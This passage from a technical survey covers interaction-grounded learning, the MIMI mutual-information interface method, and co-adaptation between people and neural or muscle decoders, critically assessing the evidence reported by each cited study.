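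Many dissatisfied people never press the button, and the program wrongly counts their other strong reactions as successes, each worth 1. To compensate, it gives the button a larger negative value. If one in ten dissatisfied reactions is a button press, each press counts as −10. Ten such reactions then add up to −10 + 9 = −1, an average of −0.1, so disliked content still ranks slightly below content that people ignore.

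In a simulation with 100 users and 100 words, half the users gave the words the opposite meanings from the other half. The method sorted both users and words into the correct two groups. A second simulation used posts from the Facebook pages of five American news outlets, with the angry reaction as the known negative signal. IGL-P served all five simulated readerships about equally well. A policy that maximised comments, as Facebook had once tried to do, increased dissatisfaction in three of the five. This result depends on the researchers' estimates of who was satisfied, which they had to make from overall counts of reactions.

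The most realistic test used millions of interactions from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. The service's existing system used a reward formula that engineers had written by hand. The two-level version produced 34 per cent more dislikes than this system. The three-level version produced 7 per cent more clicks, 3 per cent more likes and 7 per cent more dislikes, but the uncertainty in each of these three figures was large enough to include no difference. The paper's discussion says the method outperformed the hand-written formula, but these numbers support only the more cautious description beside them, that the two are equivalent. Matching a carefully tuned formula without access to it is still a good result. In a separate comparison, the three-level version received far fewer dislikes and slightly more clicks than a policy trained on clicks.

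### The first guarantees for personal codes

IGL-P came without a proof that it would work. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proof, after changing how the program turns the classifier's probabilities into rewards. With ten actions, the rule of twice the prior sets the cut-off at 0.2, so an estimate of 0.19 counts as a failure and one of 0.21 as a success. A tiny error in the classifier can therefore change the reward completely. Zhang and colleagues replace the cut-off with a ramp. When exactly one of ten actions is right, the reward is 0 for probabilities up to 0.56, then rises in a straight line to 1. A probability of 0.78 gives a reward of 0.5, and a small error in the probability causes only a small error in the reward.

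The resulting reward is designed to err on the low side. Suppose one action succeeds 90 per cent of the time, another 20 per cent and the rest never. After a success, the probability that the first action was taken is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, so it gets full credit. The second action's probability is only 0.18, so it gets no credit even when it succeeds. The estimate is never too high for any action and is correct for the best one, so the policy with the highest estimated reward is also the best in reality.

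The proof assumes that random actions usually fail in every context and that the best action succeeds often enough to stand out. It also assumes that someone who knew a person's code could read every reaction without error, which is far from true of EEG. Under these assumptions, total regret grows as *T*^(2/3) over *T* rounds, the same rate as for the original method.

Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a handwritten-digit task in which the feedback depended on the context. After a right guess, the program received a picture of the digit one above the true one, and after a wrong guess, the digit one below. A picture of a 5 therefore meant the guess was right if the true digit was 4 and wrong if it was 6. The better of their two algorithms reached 90.3 per cent accuracy with the ramp and 89.4 per cent with a hard cut-off. They call the ramp's advantage clear, but the results varied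 by about 4 percentage points across only four runs.

They also trained a program to choose among five answers to a question using only a user's written reply. The "user" was a language model that they had instructed to sound satisfied with the good answer and dissatisfied with the four bad ones. The program's choices improved, but these instructions tied every reply to the reward much more closely than real users would. (What users' reactions can reveal to language models is a matter for a later section.)

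### Feedback at the end of several steps

A robot that fetches a cup makes many movements before anyone reacts. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* extends the method to such sequences, with a single reaction at the end. Its assumption is that the reaction depends only on the person, the final situation and whether the robot succeeded, and not otherwise on the route or the last action. If the arm knocked over a glass on its way to the cup, the person's annoyance would break this assumption.

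Some final situations are dead ends. Once the robot has dropped the cup, all its remaining actions fail equally, so the person's reaction doesn't reveal which one it took, and every action keeps its prior probability. The same would happen if every action pleased the person. The data cannot distinguish these two cases, so the designer must assign such situations a value in advance, for instance zero. In all other final situations, most actions must fail and at least one must clearly stand out.

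The algorithm first learns how to reach each final situation and drops those it can rarely reach. It then acts at random in the rest to train the classifier, and builds a ramp that identifies dead ends by their even probabilities. Finally, it uses the estimated rewards to learn a policy for the whole sequence.

Its regret grows as *T*^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 lost rewards in a million episodes, compared with 10,000 for the single-step rate. The difference comes from the extra exploration needed to reach the final situations and collect enough reactions there.

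In a simulated task with three steps and five actions, the feedback equalled the reward in 70 per cent of episodes and its opposite in the other 30. The context showed which kind of episode it was, but the program had to learn how each kind affected the feedback. The average reward rose to about 0.7 over 40,000 episodes, while the best possible policy earns 0.729. The other test used about 3,700 dialogues for booking restaurants and films, in which the program chose a clarifying question and then a booking. A language model wrote the wrong options. The average reward reached 0.95 out of a possible 1.

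### Tests with live human signals

In 2021, Xie, Langford and colleagues suggested applying IGL to EEG and gestures. A limited search found no study in which an IGL program learned from a living person's brain signals. The clicks, likes and dislikes from the image service are real human reactions, but the service recorded them for other purposes, and a button press is much easier to identify than a brain response.

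The closest work with brain signals uses fNIRS but addresses a different problem. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses these signals and a small fixed dataset to train a robot. The signals influence the reward, the estimated value of each action and the priority of each recorded sequence in training.

Xie, Saran and colleagues say that their number-guessing experiment could be run with real people, more practically with fNIRS than in a scanner. With the timing they simulated, 666 trials would take four to five hours, and the person's code would have to stay the same throughout. The experimenter could ask the person to write down each number and hide these notes from the learning program until the end. The notes would show how many guesses were right. They would also allow a classifier test like the one for conditional independence. When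 the program wrongly guessed 8, a classifier should not be able to tell from the feedback whether the person was thinking of 7 or 9.

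## Learning an interface from the commands alone

Interaction-grounded learning needs a reaction to the machine's actions and a reference policy that usually fails. A person steering a cursor with an unfamiliar device may give no separate reaction, but they keep sending commands and the cursor keeps moving. Reddy and colleagues' method, MIMI (short for "mutual information-maximizing interface"), learns from these commands and movements alone, without rewards, labelled examples or a list of goals. It assumes that people give less noisy commands when an interface is easier to understand. An interface here is any rule that turns commands into actions, such as the rule that moves a cursor when a mouse moves.

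### Entropy and mutual information

The *entropy* of a person's commands measures, in bits, how hard they are to predict:

*H*(command) = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

The sum runs over the possible commands, and *p* is the proportion of the time the person gives each one. If someone presses four keys equally often, the entropy is 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify the key. The entropy is 0 if they always press the same key.

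Mutual information, the measure that Hu and colleagues used to choose a reward decoder, is the part of this entropy that disappears when we learn something else, such as how the cursor moved:

*I*(command; movement) = *H*(command) − *H*(command | movement)

Suppose the four keys move a cursor up, down, left and right. The movement identifies the key, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 2 bits. If a fault makes the "down" key move the cursor up, an upward movement could come from either of two keys, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Upward movements now make up half the total, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits on average and the mutual information falls to 1.5 bits.

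MIMI scores an interface by the mutual information between a command and the change that follows it:

score = *I*(command; state before and state after)

The state is whatever the machine records about the situation, for example the cursor's position.

### Trying one interface after another

The program starts with a random interface, and the person makes ten attempts at whatever they want to do. For each step, the program stores the command and the states before and after it. As in action-inclusive IGL, a neural network then learns to tell the real combinations from shuffled ones. Here, the shuffled combinations contain a command from another moment. The better the network tells them apart, the higher the estimated score. The program computes the score on records that it kept out of the training, so that memorising the training records does not raise it.

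Fully training such a network would keep the person waiting, so the program stops after 1,000 steps. Reddy and colleagues argue that this is enough because the program only has to rank interfaces, not measure their scores accurately.

A second model, a Gaussian process, then predicts the scores of interfaces the person has not tried and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program picks an interface that looks promising, the person makes ten more attempts, and the cycle repeats.

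### The noise term cancels

Reddy and colleagues build the score from two quantities. One is the person's *influence*, which is how much a command helps us predict the next state when we already know the current one. They point out that influence alone can't identify a good interface. Scrambling the keys of a keyboard makes it much harder to use but doesn't change influence, because each key still types its own letter.

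They therefore add a quantity that we can call *predictability*, the mutual information between the current state and the command. If confused people give noisier commands, the situation says less about what they will press. Written out, the two quantities are

predictability = *H*(command) − *H*(command | state)

influence = *H*(command | state) − *H*(command | state, next state)

*H*(command | state) represents the noise in the person's commands. It has a minus sign in one line and a plus sign in the other, so it vanishes from the sum:

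score = *H*(command) − *H*(command | state, next state)

In a simple example with the four keys, each place on the track calls for one particular direction, and the four directions are equally common. The person always presses the correct key with the ordinary layout, but a scrambled layout confuses them so much that they pick one of the four keys at random.

| | Predictability | Influence | Score |
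|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layout | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Scrambled layout | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

With the ordinary layout, we can predict from the place both which key the person will press and where they will go, so knowing the key adds no information. With the scrambled layout, the place gives no information about the key, but the key determines the movement. Confusion moves 2 bits from one column to the other without changing the total.

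A confused person can even score higher than a skilled one. On a track that mostly runs upwards, a skilled person might press "up" 70 per cent of the time and each other key 10 per cent, which gives a score of 1.36 bits. A confused person who presses all four keys equally scores 2 bits. Reddy and colleagues give the derivation in their paper but don't discuss how the cancellation affects their argument.

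Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a related result about goals. In their example, a person pursues one of two goals. The interface delivers that goal 90 per cent of the time and otherwise fails in a way that reveals nothing about it. The outcome then carries 0.9 bits of information about the person's goal. If the interface swaps the two goals, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want.

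They treat the scrambled keyboard as a one-step case of this result. They describe the predictability term as a remedy that depends on an assumption about noisy users, and don't mention that the noise cancels. They prefer to measure how likely the person would be to attain each goal if they pursued it. This measure does collapse when the outcomes are swapped, but it requires a list of possible goals, which MIMI was designed to do without.

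### Tests on recordings and with people

Despite this problem, the score tracked success in most of the tests. Reddy and colleagues first applied it to 540,000 recorded steps from earlier experiments, where they knew how well people had done. Participants had typed by looking at one of eight buttons, used their gaze to make a simulated robot arm flip a switch or reach for a bottle, or landed a simulated spacecraft with a keyboard. Each person had used at least two interfaces.

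The researchers compared scores with success using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation averaged 0.43 over five datasets, and the score predicted success in four of them. In all five, the interface with the highest average score also had the highest average success. This is limited evidence because the datasets included few interfaces, and one of the spacecraft datasets had only two.

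The typing data also show that predictability can't be the whole explanation. Every typing attempt started from the same state, with no button pressed. A state that never varies can't predict anything, so predictability was zero for every interface. The correlation was still 0.45, which must have come from how consistently people's gaze matched the button the interface selected.

The main live test used a mouse whose direction the software had rotated by an unknown angle. Twelve people steered a cursor from the centre of the screen to a target. Each tried five random angles and, in a separate phase, up to 30 angles chosen by MIMI, with ten attempts at each. Within half an hour, the program found angles that worked much better than random ones, and people's paths to the target went from curved to nearly straight. The rank correlation between score and success was 0.87.

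Participants rated the statement "the system improved over time" 5.8 out of 7 with MIMI and 3.3 with random angles. Their ratings of how much they felt in control were 4.9 with MIMI and 4.1 with random angles, but the difference could be due to chance. Random angles are also a weak baseline, so the result shows that the search can find a usable angle, but not that it works as well as a minute of calibration.

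For most participants, the program settled near either 0 degrees, where the cursor follows the mouse, or 180 degrees, where it moves the opposite way. The score doesn't distinguish between the two, just as the sounds in the lamp example fit two opposite codes. Settling near 180 degrees does less harm here because the person is still steering and can reverse their own commands. One participant described imagining the opposite of what they would normally do, and another found angles near 0 or 180 degrees easier than those near 90 or 270.

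In the last test, Reddy, the paper's first author, landed a simulated spacecraft with hand gestures. A webcam measured the distance from the thumb to each of the other four fingertips, and the interface turned these distances into settings for the main engine and the side thrusters. After 200 attempts, Reddy could usually avoid crashing and occasionally landed successfully. Touching the index finger to the thumb fired the right thruster, and curling all the fingers slightly fired the main engine. No gesture fired the left thruster without the main engine, but the craft was descending anyway, so alternating between the two sides was enough to keep it level. Reddy was the only user in this test and an expert who knew how the program worked, so the result is weak evidence of how a new user would do.

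### What the score may be measuring

If the noise cancels, something else must explain why the score followed success so closely. The explanations below are inferences from the formula and the experimental design, not published findings.

Bad interfaces may lose commands at the edges of the screen. Reddy and colleagues report that people with a rotated mouse sometimes got stuck at the edges because they forgot how to steer away. In the top right corner, "up" and "right" both leave the cursor where it is, so we can't tell which one the person pressed. Suppose a confused person spends half their time in that corner and presses the four keys equally often. Half of their presses there leave 1 bit of doubt, so the remaining entropy is ½ × ½ × 1 = 0.25 bits and the score falls from 2 to 1.75. The lower score would then reflect lost commands instead of noisy ones.

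People may also stop using some commands. Random interfaces for the spacecraft sometimes required uncomfortable hand positions or never fired the side thrusters. Someone who stops using two of four keys can score at most 1 bit. The score would then be a reasonable guide to which interfaces let people use all their commands, but it still wouldn't distinguish an ordinary keyboard from a scrambled one.

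The neural network's unfinished training could also matter. In the mouse test, the cursor moves only a little at each step, so a network whose training stops early may miss the link between a command and the movement it causes. The link between the command and the cursor's position is easier to find. A person who steers well holds the mouse near the target while the cursor travels towards it, so a cursor on the right usually goes with a mouse on the right (or on the left if control is inverted, which is just as easy to learn). A network that has found only this second link is estimating predictability, which does fall when people are confused. In the four-key example, it would give the ordinary layout 2 bits and the scrambled one 0. The method might therefore work partly because the estimate is inaccurate, in which case a better estimator would make the method worse.

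These explanations can be tested with the data and notebooks in the public repository, *MIMI*, which reproduce the paper's figures. A researcher could remove the steps at the edges of the screen and see how much of the 0.87 remains. They could also train the network for longer, and estimate predictability and influence separately, to see whether early stopping matters.

### When a good assistant gets a low score

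In one of the two spacecraft datasets, the correlation was initially strongly negative, with better interfaces getting lower scores. People in that experiment had flown with a shared-autonomy assistant that prevented crashes by ignoring many of their commands. An ignored command has no effect on the next state, so the score fell when the assistant intervened. But the assistant gave people more influence over where the craft ended up, because a pilot who hasn't crashed can keep steering.

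Reddy and colleagues responded by comparing each command with the state Δ steps later instead of the next one:

score = *I*(command; state now and state Δ steps later)

The correlation became positive when they set Δ to 1,000 steps, the maximum length of a flight. They used the same approach for the bottle task, measuring influence on the final state there too.

They could see that a delay of 1,000 was a better choice than 1 because they knew how well each flight had gone. A program learning a new person's interface doesn't have this information, and the right delay depends on what the person is doing. A push on a wheelchair's joystick should take effect at once, but a request for a cup of tea should take effect several minutes later. Reddy and colleagues call this the main limit on how generally their method applies. Changing Δ also doesn't restore the noise term, which cancels for any delay.

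In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) measure how much a person's action influences the state at a random future time, with nearer times more likely, so they don't have to commit to a single delay. If the chance of looking one step further is always 90 per cent, the average delay is about ten steps. The designer still has to choose that percentage, so the method reduces the problem without removing it. Myers and colleagues also measure only influence, not predictability, and their machine already knows which actions the person took.

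They prove that high influence guarantees people a certain average reward if the machine looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that every pattern of preferences over the states is equally likely, and that people can eventually reach every state. Real preferences are much narrower. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that can either let a person reach any of four goals or let them flip seven switches that nobody cares about. Over three steps, the switches offer 9 bits of possible influence and the goals only 3.7, so a robot that maximises possible influence would choose the switches and block all four goals. This objection is weaker against a score like MIMI's, which is based on what people actually do, because a person who ignores the switches exerts no influence through them.

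### Successors

The closest successor, *LIMIT* (Christie and Losey, 2023), works in the opposite direction, from machine to person. It describes a device that has the location of a person's lost phone and must convey it with coloured lights that have no agreed meaning. The device learns to choose signals that make the person's movements depend as closely as possible on the phone's location.

Christie and Losey acknowledge that a reversed code would meet this aim equally well. If the person walks left whenever the phone is on the right, their movements still depend perfectly on its location. The method relies on the person to notice the reversal and change their interpretation, which the experiments allowed by showing the correct answer after each attempt. In a test with 11 people, the method produced smaller errors than a rival system when the signals were lights. With sounds and air pressure,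 errors were similar but people using the method finished faster. The rival system used MIMI's search procedure but took the true reward as its score, so the comparison doesn't test MIMI's score.

Mutual information also allows codes that are consistent but awkward. Christie, Nemlekar and Losey (2024), in *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors*, give the example of a self-driving car that shows its driving style with a light. Full brightness could mean aggressive, half brightness defensive and no light something in between. Each style has its own signal, so this code conveys as much information as an orderly scale. To rule it out, they add the expectation that similar meanings have similar signals and opposite meanings have opposite signals. Fifteen participants preferred the resulting interfaces. These expectations still leave two sensible scales, one in which a bright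 light means aggressive and one in which it means defensive.

Some recent methods also learn without a reward, but in settings where the machine can already read the person's actions. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) adapts the influence score to assistants that complete a person's text. The entropy of a person's next words limits how much influence they can have, so the assistant learns to write the predictable parts and leave the real choices to the person. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025), a machine that observed people's actions but not their cost functions consistently converged on the outcome the people preferred.

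A limited search found no later study that tried MIMI's score on brain or muscle signals, although Reddy and colleagues suggest using it for people who are completely paralysed. One obstacle is that a decoder for brain signals can need many more adjustable numbers. Their largest interface had 8 and took 200 attempts to learn, while a simple linear decoder that turns the 192 firing rates of a cursor implant into a two-dimensional velocity has at least 384.

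## When the person and the machine adapt to each other

In the MIMI experiment, people whose mouse worked backwards could still reach the target because they learned to push the opposite way. People who can see what a machine does with their signals change those signals to suit it, so they partly make their own code. Most of the methods described so far treat that code as a fact to be discovered. In *co-adaptation*, the person and the machine learn at the same time, each adjusting to the other.

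Monkeys can make much larger changes than reversing a direction. Ganguly and Carmena trained a decoder on 10 to 15 neurons in a monkey's motor cortex and then left it unchanged for several weeks. The neurons' activity settled into a stable pattern that gave accurate control of a cursor, as Lebedev (2017) describes in a commentary on *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*. The researchers also randomly shuffled a decoder's weights among the neurons, so that it had no relation to the monkey's arm movements. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Monkeys control computer with thought*, the monkeys learned the shuffled decoder in about three days. They did so by changing their neural code to fit a decoder that had originally described it badly.

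### Settling on a code

A person can get the lamp to do what they want in the same way. Suppose the person wants it on, but the machine has the two sounds reversed and never corrects this. It keeps the lamp off however often the person protests with B. If the person then tries A, the lamp comes on. From then on they can use A for no and B for yes, and the machine's original mistake no longer matters.

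The philosopher David Lewis analysed this kind of situation in 1969 as a *signalling game*. A sender knows the state of the world and picks a signal, and a receiver picks an action based only on that signal. Both succeed if the action fits the state. With two states, two signals and two actions, there are two perfect codes, which Lewis called signalling systems. For example, a short burst of muscle activity can mean "open the hand" and a long one "close it", or the other way round. Neither code is better, so the person and the machine only need to settle on the same one.

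Each of these codes is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither party can do better by changing its choice alone. But the game also has equilibria in which the signals convey nothing. Suppose a wearer wants the hand open half the time but always sends the same burst, and the decoder opens the hand whatever it receives. The hand does what the wearer wants half the time. The wearer gains nothing by varying the burst, because the decoder ignores it, and the decoder's designer gains nothing by making it respond, because the bursts carry no information. With three or more states, a code can also get stuck distinguishing some states and merging others.

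When the wearer and the decoder learn at the same time, they can also fail to settle on a shared code. If there are two possible codes and each side uses a different one, every action is wrong. Either side can fix this by switching, but if both switch after every failure, they stay mismatched forever. If each instead switches independently with probability one half, there is a one-half chance in each round that exactly one switches, so they need two rounds on average to agree.

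### Two learners correcting the same error

The problem also arises when both sides make gradual adjustments. Suppose a person wants a cursor to move 1 centimetre to the right. They produce a signal of strength *e*, the decoder multiplies it by *d*, and the cursor moves *e* × *d* centimetres. Both sides try to reduce half the squared error, ½(1 − *e* × *d*)², by gradient descent, which means that each repeatedly changes its own gain in the direction that reduces the error:

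new *e* = *e* + *α* × *d* × (1 − *e* × *d*)

new *d* = *d* + *β* × *e* × (1 − *e* × *d*)

The step sizes *α* and *β* determine how strongly the person and the decoder react to an error. When *e* and *d* are both close to 1, an error of *r* makes the person raise *e* by about *αr* and the decoder raise *d* by about *βr*. The product rises by about (*α* + *β*)*r*, so

new error ≈ (1 − *α* − *β*) × old error

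If only one side learns, with a step size of 1.5, each update multiplies the error by −0.5. The cursor overshoots each time, but the error shrinks from 0.01 to roughly −0.005 and then 0.0025. If both sides use 1.5, the multiplier is −2, and the error grows from 0.01 to −0.02, 0.04 and −0.08. The best step size for a lone learner is 1, which removes almost the whole error at once. If both sides use it, each corrects the whole error, and the cursor ends up just as far off in the opposite direction.

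The error shrinks only if *α* + *β* is between 0 and 2. A designer can choose *β* but doesn't know *α*, which differs between people and may change as they get tired or more skilled.

Like a signalling game, the model has many solutions. A strong signal with a low decoder gain (*e* = 2, *d* = 0.5) works as well as *e* = *d* = 1, and so does the inverted code, *e* = *d* = −1. The equivalent of the uninformative code is *e* = *d* = 0, where neither update changes anything because a change on one side alone has no effect on the cursor.

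Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, analyses a more general version of this game. Since every pair of gains with a product of 1 is equally good, noise can make both gains wander even when the cursor is accurate. Madduri therefore gives each side a cost equal to the whole squared error, (1 − *e* × *d*)², plus a penalty for effort, *λ* times the square of that side's own gain. If both sides have the same penalty, only two useful solutions remain:

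*e* = *d* = +√(1 − *λ*) and *e* = *d* = −√(1 − *λ*)

With *λ* at 0.1, the gains settle either both at about 0.95 or both at about −0.95, and the cursor covers 0.9 of the distance, so stability comes with some loss of accuracy. The starting point determines which of the two codes the pair reaches.

Madduri works out the safe step sizes for a penalty of ½. At this value, the formulas imply that the two learners no longer disturb each other near the solution, so each can use any step size that would be safe if it learned alone. But the cursor then covers only half the distance. With smaller penalties, the learners disturb each other again, so a designer has to consider how fast the person is learning.

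### A test with muscle signals

Madduri, Burden, Orsborn and colleagues tested predictions from this model on 14 people, who used their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target. An array of 64 electrodes recorded the muscle activity. Each person did 16 five-minute trials, and the decoder started every trial with random weights. About every 20 seconds, the software calculated which decoder would have worked best on the most recent data and moved the current decoder towards it, a quarter of the way in the slow version and three quarters in the fast version.

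All 14 people changed their muscle activity during the trials, so both the person and the decoder were learning. People tracked the target better and improved more during each trial with the slow decoder than with the fast one. Their code changed less with the fast decoder, which Madduri interprets as a sign that the decoder was changing too quickly for them to match.

The result agrees with the model but has another possible explanation. A decoder that moves three quarters of the way towards a fit on 20 seconds of data also takes on much of the noise in that data, so it might do worse even with a person who wasn't learning. To separate the two explanations, researchers could replay recorded muscle signals, which can't adapt, through both decoders and see how much of the difference remains.

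The other predictions concerned effort and the decoder's starting weights. Changing the penalty on the decoder's gains changed the size of people's own gains but not their accuracy, as expected if accuracy depends only on the product of the two. The starting weights didn't affect accuracy either, but they may have influenced which code people learned.

Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, reports that the study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and quotes Orsborn as saying that the design of co-adaptive interfaces had previously been "always ad hoc". In the experiment, the software knew where the target was and used this to calculate each new decoder. The experiment therefore shows how a person and a machine can build a code when the goal is known, but it doesn't test whether they could do so if the machine also had to infer what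 the person wanted.

### Should the decoder keep adapting?

If people can learn a shuffled decoder, a designer could choose one good decoder and have the person learn it. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) argue for this on theoretical grounds in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Co-adaptation ends, at best, with a decoder and a way of using it that suit each other. A designer who could calculate that decoder in advance could supply it on the first day, and the person would only have to learn the matching code. In the two-gain model, if co-adaptation would end with *e* = 2 and *d* = 0.5, the designer can set *d* to 0.5 from the start. Co-adaptation therefore can't end with better performance than a person would reach by fully learning to use the best fixed decoder.

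The argument leaves out drift, and it assumes that the designer knows how noisy each signal is, what the person is trying to achieve and which codes they can learn. Merel and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation may be impossible without this knowledge, but point out that the same gaps make adaptive decoders hard to tune.

The researchers tested the idea with a simulated prosthesis. A camera system tracked participants' body movements, which drove a set of artificial neurons, and a decoder turned the neurons' noisy activity into the position of a cursor on a line. The researchers made the natural way of controlling the cursor, moving both hands left or right, noisier than other movements. One decoder was based on people's natural movements, while the other was calculated to be optimal and relied on the less noisy signals, so people had to discover an unfamiliar way of moving to use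 it.

People learned codes that roughly matched each decoder, and in nearly all comparisons they reached targets faster with the calculated one. In one of the three set-ups, two participants showed little difference because they happened to use mostly one hand, which changed the distance between their hands and gave the natural decoder a good signal too. The experiment shows that people can learn and benefit from a calculated decoder, but it did not directly compare this with an adaptive decoder, because both decoders were fixed.

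In *Closed-loop decoder adaptation shapes neural plasticity for skillful neuroprosthetic control* (2014), Orsborn and colleagues let a decoder adapt only until a monkey could move a cursor to all parts of the screen. They then kept the decoder constant, updating it only when performance dropped or the recorded neurons changed. The monkeys kept improving after the decoder stopped adapting. Neurons were more likely to change their preferred direction if the initial decoder had assigned them the wrong one, which suggests that the brain was correcting the decoder's mistakes.

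With a decoder retrained every day, the monkeys still did the task well, but their movements didn't become more accurate from day to day, so practice alone can't explain the improvement in the other condition. However, daily retraining also started from a different decoder and used different neurons each time. This is good evidence that starting afresh every day prevents learning, but weaker evidence that changing the decoder a little at a time would.

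In a second experiment, the monkeys had to press on a force sensor with one arm while moving the cursor with their brain activity. This disrupted their control of the cursor at first, but they improved over the following sessions, and doing both tasks on the same day didn't worsen their performance on the cursor task alone. This matters for everyday use because people will want to turn their heads or talk while using an implant.

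An adaptive decoder may also change what the brain learns. *Assistive sensory-motor perturbations influence learned neural representations* studies monkeys that practised for days with a decoder that adapted to improve or maintain their performance. Information about the task became concentrated in fewer neurons, which did not happen with fixed decoders. *Sensorimotor Perturbations to Study Neural Computations of Motor Learning* (2026), a thesis that includes this research, concludes that assistance changes how the brain assigns credit for success. If a decoder corrects most errors, many neurons may not need to change. A code that depends on few neurons could be easier to read, but performance would probably drop more if the implant lost contact with one of them.

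One argument for continued adaptation is that some people can't wait for practice to work. Madduri notes that learning a new interface can take hours or days, and that people abandon more than 40 per cent of upper-limb prostheses, partly because the devices are hard to use. *Learning to operate a high-dimensional hand via a low-dimensional controller* (2023) cites many studies in which people learned whatever mapping they were given, but its own participants struggled to move a virtual hand's fingers by moving their wrists. The muscle interface didn't seem to be the main cause, and the researchers recommend finding better ways to teach people how the controller works.

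Adaptive decoders don't work well for everyone. In an EEG study of 168 new users that Madduri cites, 22 per cent couldn't achieve efficient control even with an adaptive decoder, possibly because they couldn't change the signal features it used.

Drift is the strongest reason to keep adapting a decoder. *Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetics* (2026), a review, considers continuous recalibration during use essential for everyday devices. In the two-gain model, if drift adds 0.02 to the error at every step, the error settles at 0.02 / (*α* + *β*). For a person with a step size *α* of 0.1, that is 0.2 with a fixed decoder, but about 0.07 if the decoder also adapts with a step size *β* of 0.2. Raising *β* further reduces this error but makes the decoder respond more to noise and brings *α* + *β* closer to the limit of 2.

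The model leaves out the memory that the fixed decoder is supposed to protect. A person in the model who loses a good value of *e* can find it again as easily as the first time. The monkeys in these experiments, however, built up a skill over days and kept it. A large correction to the decoder could remove the current error but also make earlier practice useless.

The experiments therefore favour small or occasional updates over both extremes. The 2023 review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* concludes that complete daily retraining disrupts learning, whereas occasional adaptation produces signs of skill similar to those seen with fixed decoders, even when the signals drift gradually. Madduri describes a human example, reported by Silversmith and colleagues in 2020, in which adaptive decoding gave consistent performance over months. Once the participant's code for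 moving a cursor was stable, they learned to add a mouse click without getting worse at steering.

The best amount of adaptation depends on the person and the device. Someone using an implant for the first time has little skill to lose, so large updates do them little harm. After months of practice, the same update could do more harm than the drift it corrects.

### Communicative capital

The skill that a sudden update can destroy is partly knowledge about the machine. In *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents*, Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues (2017) use the term *communicative capital* for the shared signals, expectations and knowledge that a person and a machine build up through interaction. They compare it to compression, because a short signal can stand for a longer message if the receiver can fill in the rest. For example, when two people reach for the same object, a brief hesitation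 is enough to communicate without words.

The wearer of a prosthetic arm with a fixed mechanism has to do all the learning. If the arm makes predictions about its wearer, and the wearer knows this, both can contribute. *Communicative capital* (2022) gives the example of commercial pattern-recognition prostheses, which learn from muscle activity that the wearer demonstrates. Wearers get better at giving clear demonstrations, partly because they know the device is learning from them. They can then control more functions than with conventional EMG control, which needs a separate pair of opposing muscles for each movement of a joint.

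Another example is an arm that learns to predict when its wearer will switch from one joint to another, so the wearer has to signal less. Suppose the wearer controls four joints one at a time and presses a switch to step through the other three. If the wearer is equally likely to want any of these, reaching the right one takes two presses on average. If the arm puts the joint it predicts first in the list and is right 80 per cent of the time, the average falls to 1.3 presses (assuming that the other two joints are equally likely when it's wrong).

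Predictions can also make what the wearer has learned less useful. With a fixed list, a wearer may know without looking that two presses select the wrist. If the arm keeps changing the order, the wearer has to check it before every switch, and may save presses but still take longer. The dispute over adaptive decoders involves the same trade-off, which is a reason to measure how much time and attention an update requires from the wearer, as well as how many errors it removes.

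Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues also consider machines that pursue goals, such as an arm whose wearer trains it with rewards. Communicative capital then includes the wearer's expectations about what the arm is trying to do, as well as a shared set of signals.

### A machine with a different goal

In Lewis's games both parties want the same outcome, and in the two-gain model they reduce the same error. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied what happens when the goals differ. They ran three experiments with 20 people each. Participants moved a mouse or a finger on a touchscreen to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The height of the bar depended on the person's action *h* and on an action *m* by the machine, which the person couldn't see. The machine adapted to reduce a cost of its own:

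machine's cost = ½*m*² − *h* × *m* + *h*²

This cost is lowest when both actions are 0. For any given *h*, the machine does best by copying it, with *m* = *h*.

An invented example shows how the machine's way of learning can change the outcome. Suppose the person wants the bar as low as possible, and its height is (*h* − 2)² + (*m* + 1)². The person would then like *h* to be 2 and *m* to be −1.

| What the machine does | *h* | *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
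|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts slowly towards *m* = *h* | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Copies *h* immediately | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.125 |
| Always plays *m* = 2*h* | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

When the machine adjusts slowly, its action hardly changes while the person tries different values of *h*, so the person chooses 2 and the machine gradually follows. This outcome is the Nash equilibrium. When the machine copies immediately, the person notices that raising *h* beyond 0.5 makes the bar taller, and stops there. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player leads and takes the other's response into account. When the machine doubles *h*, any movement away from 0 makes the bar taller, so the person stays at 0, where the machine's cost is lowest.

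In the first experiment, Chasnov and colleagues varied only how fast the machine adapted. As it adapted faster, people's behaviour moved from the Nash equilibrium to the Stackelberg equilibrium, which was better for them. The researchers point out that this wouldn't have happened if people had also been using gradient descent, because changing the speed of one gradient learner doesn't change where the pair can settle. Instead, people seemed to find the best action given whatever rule the machine was following. This is a reason to be cautious about the two-gain model, which treats the person as a gradient learner. Steps that are too large may still cause problems, as the model predicts, but its exact limit of 2 probably doesn't apply to people.

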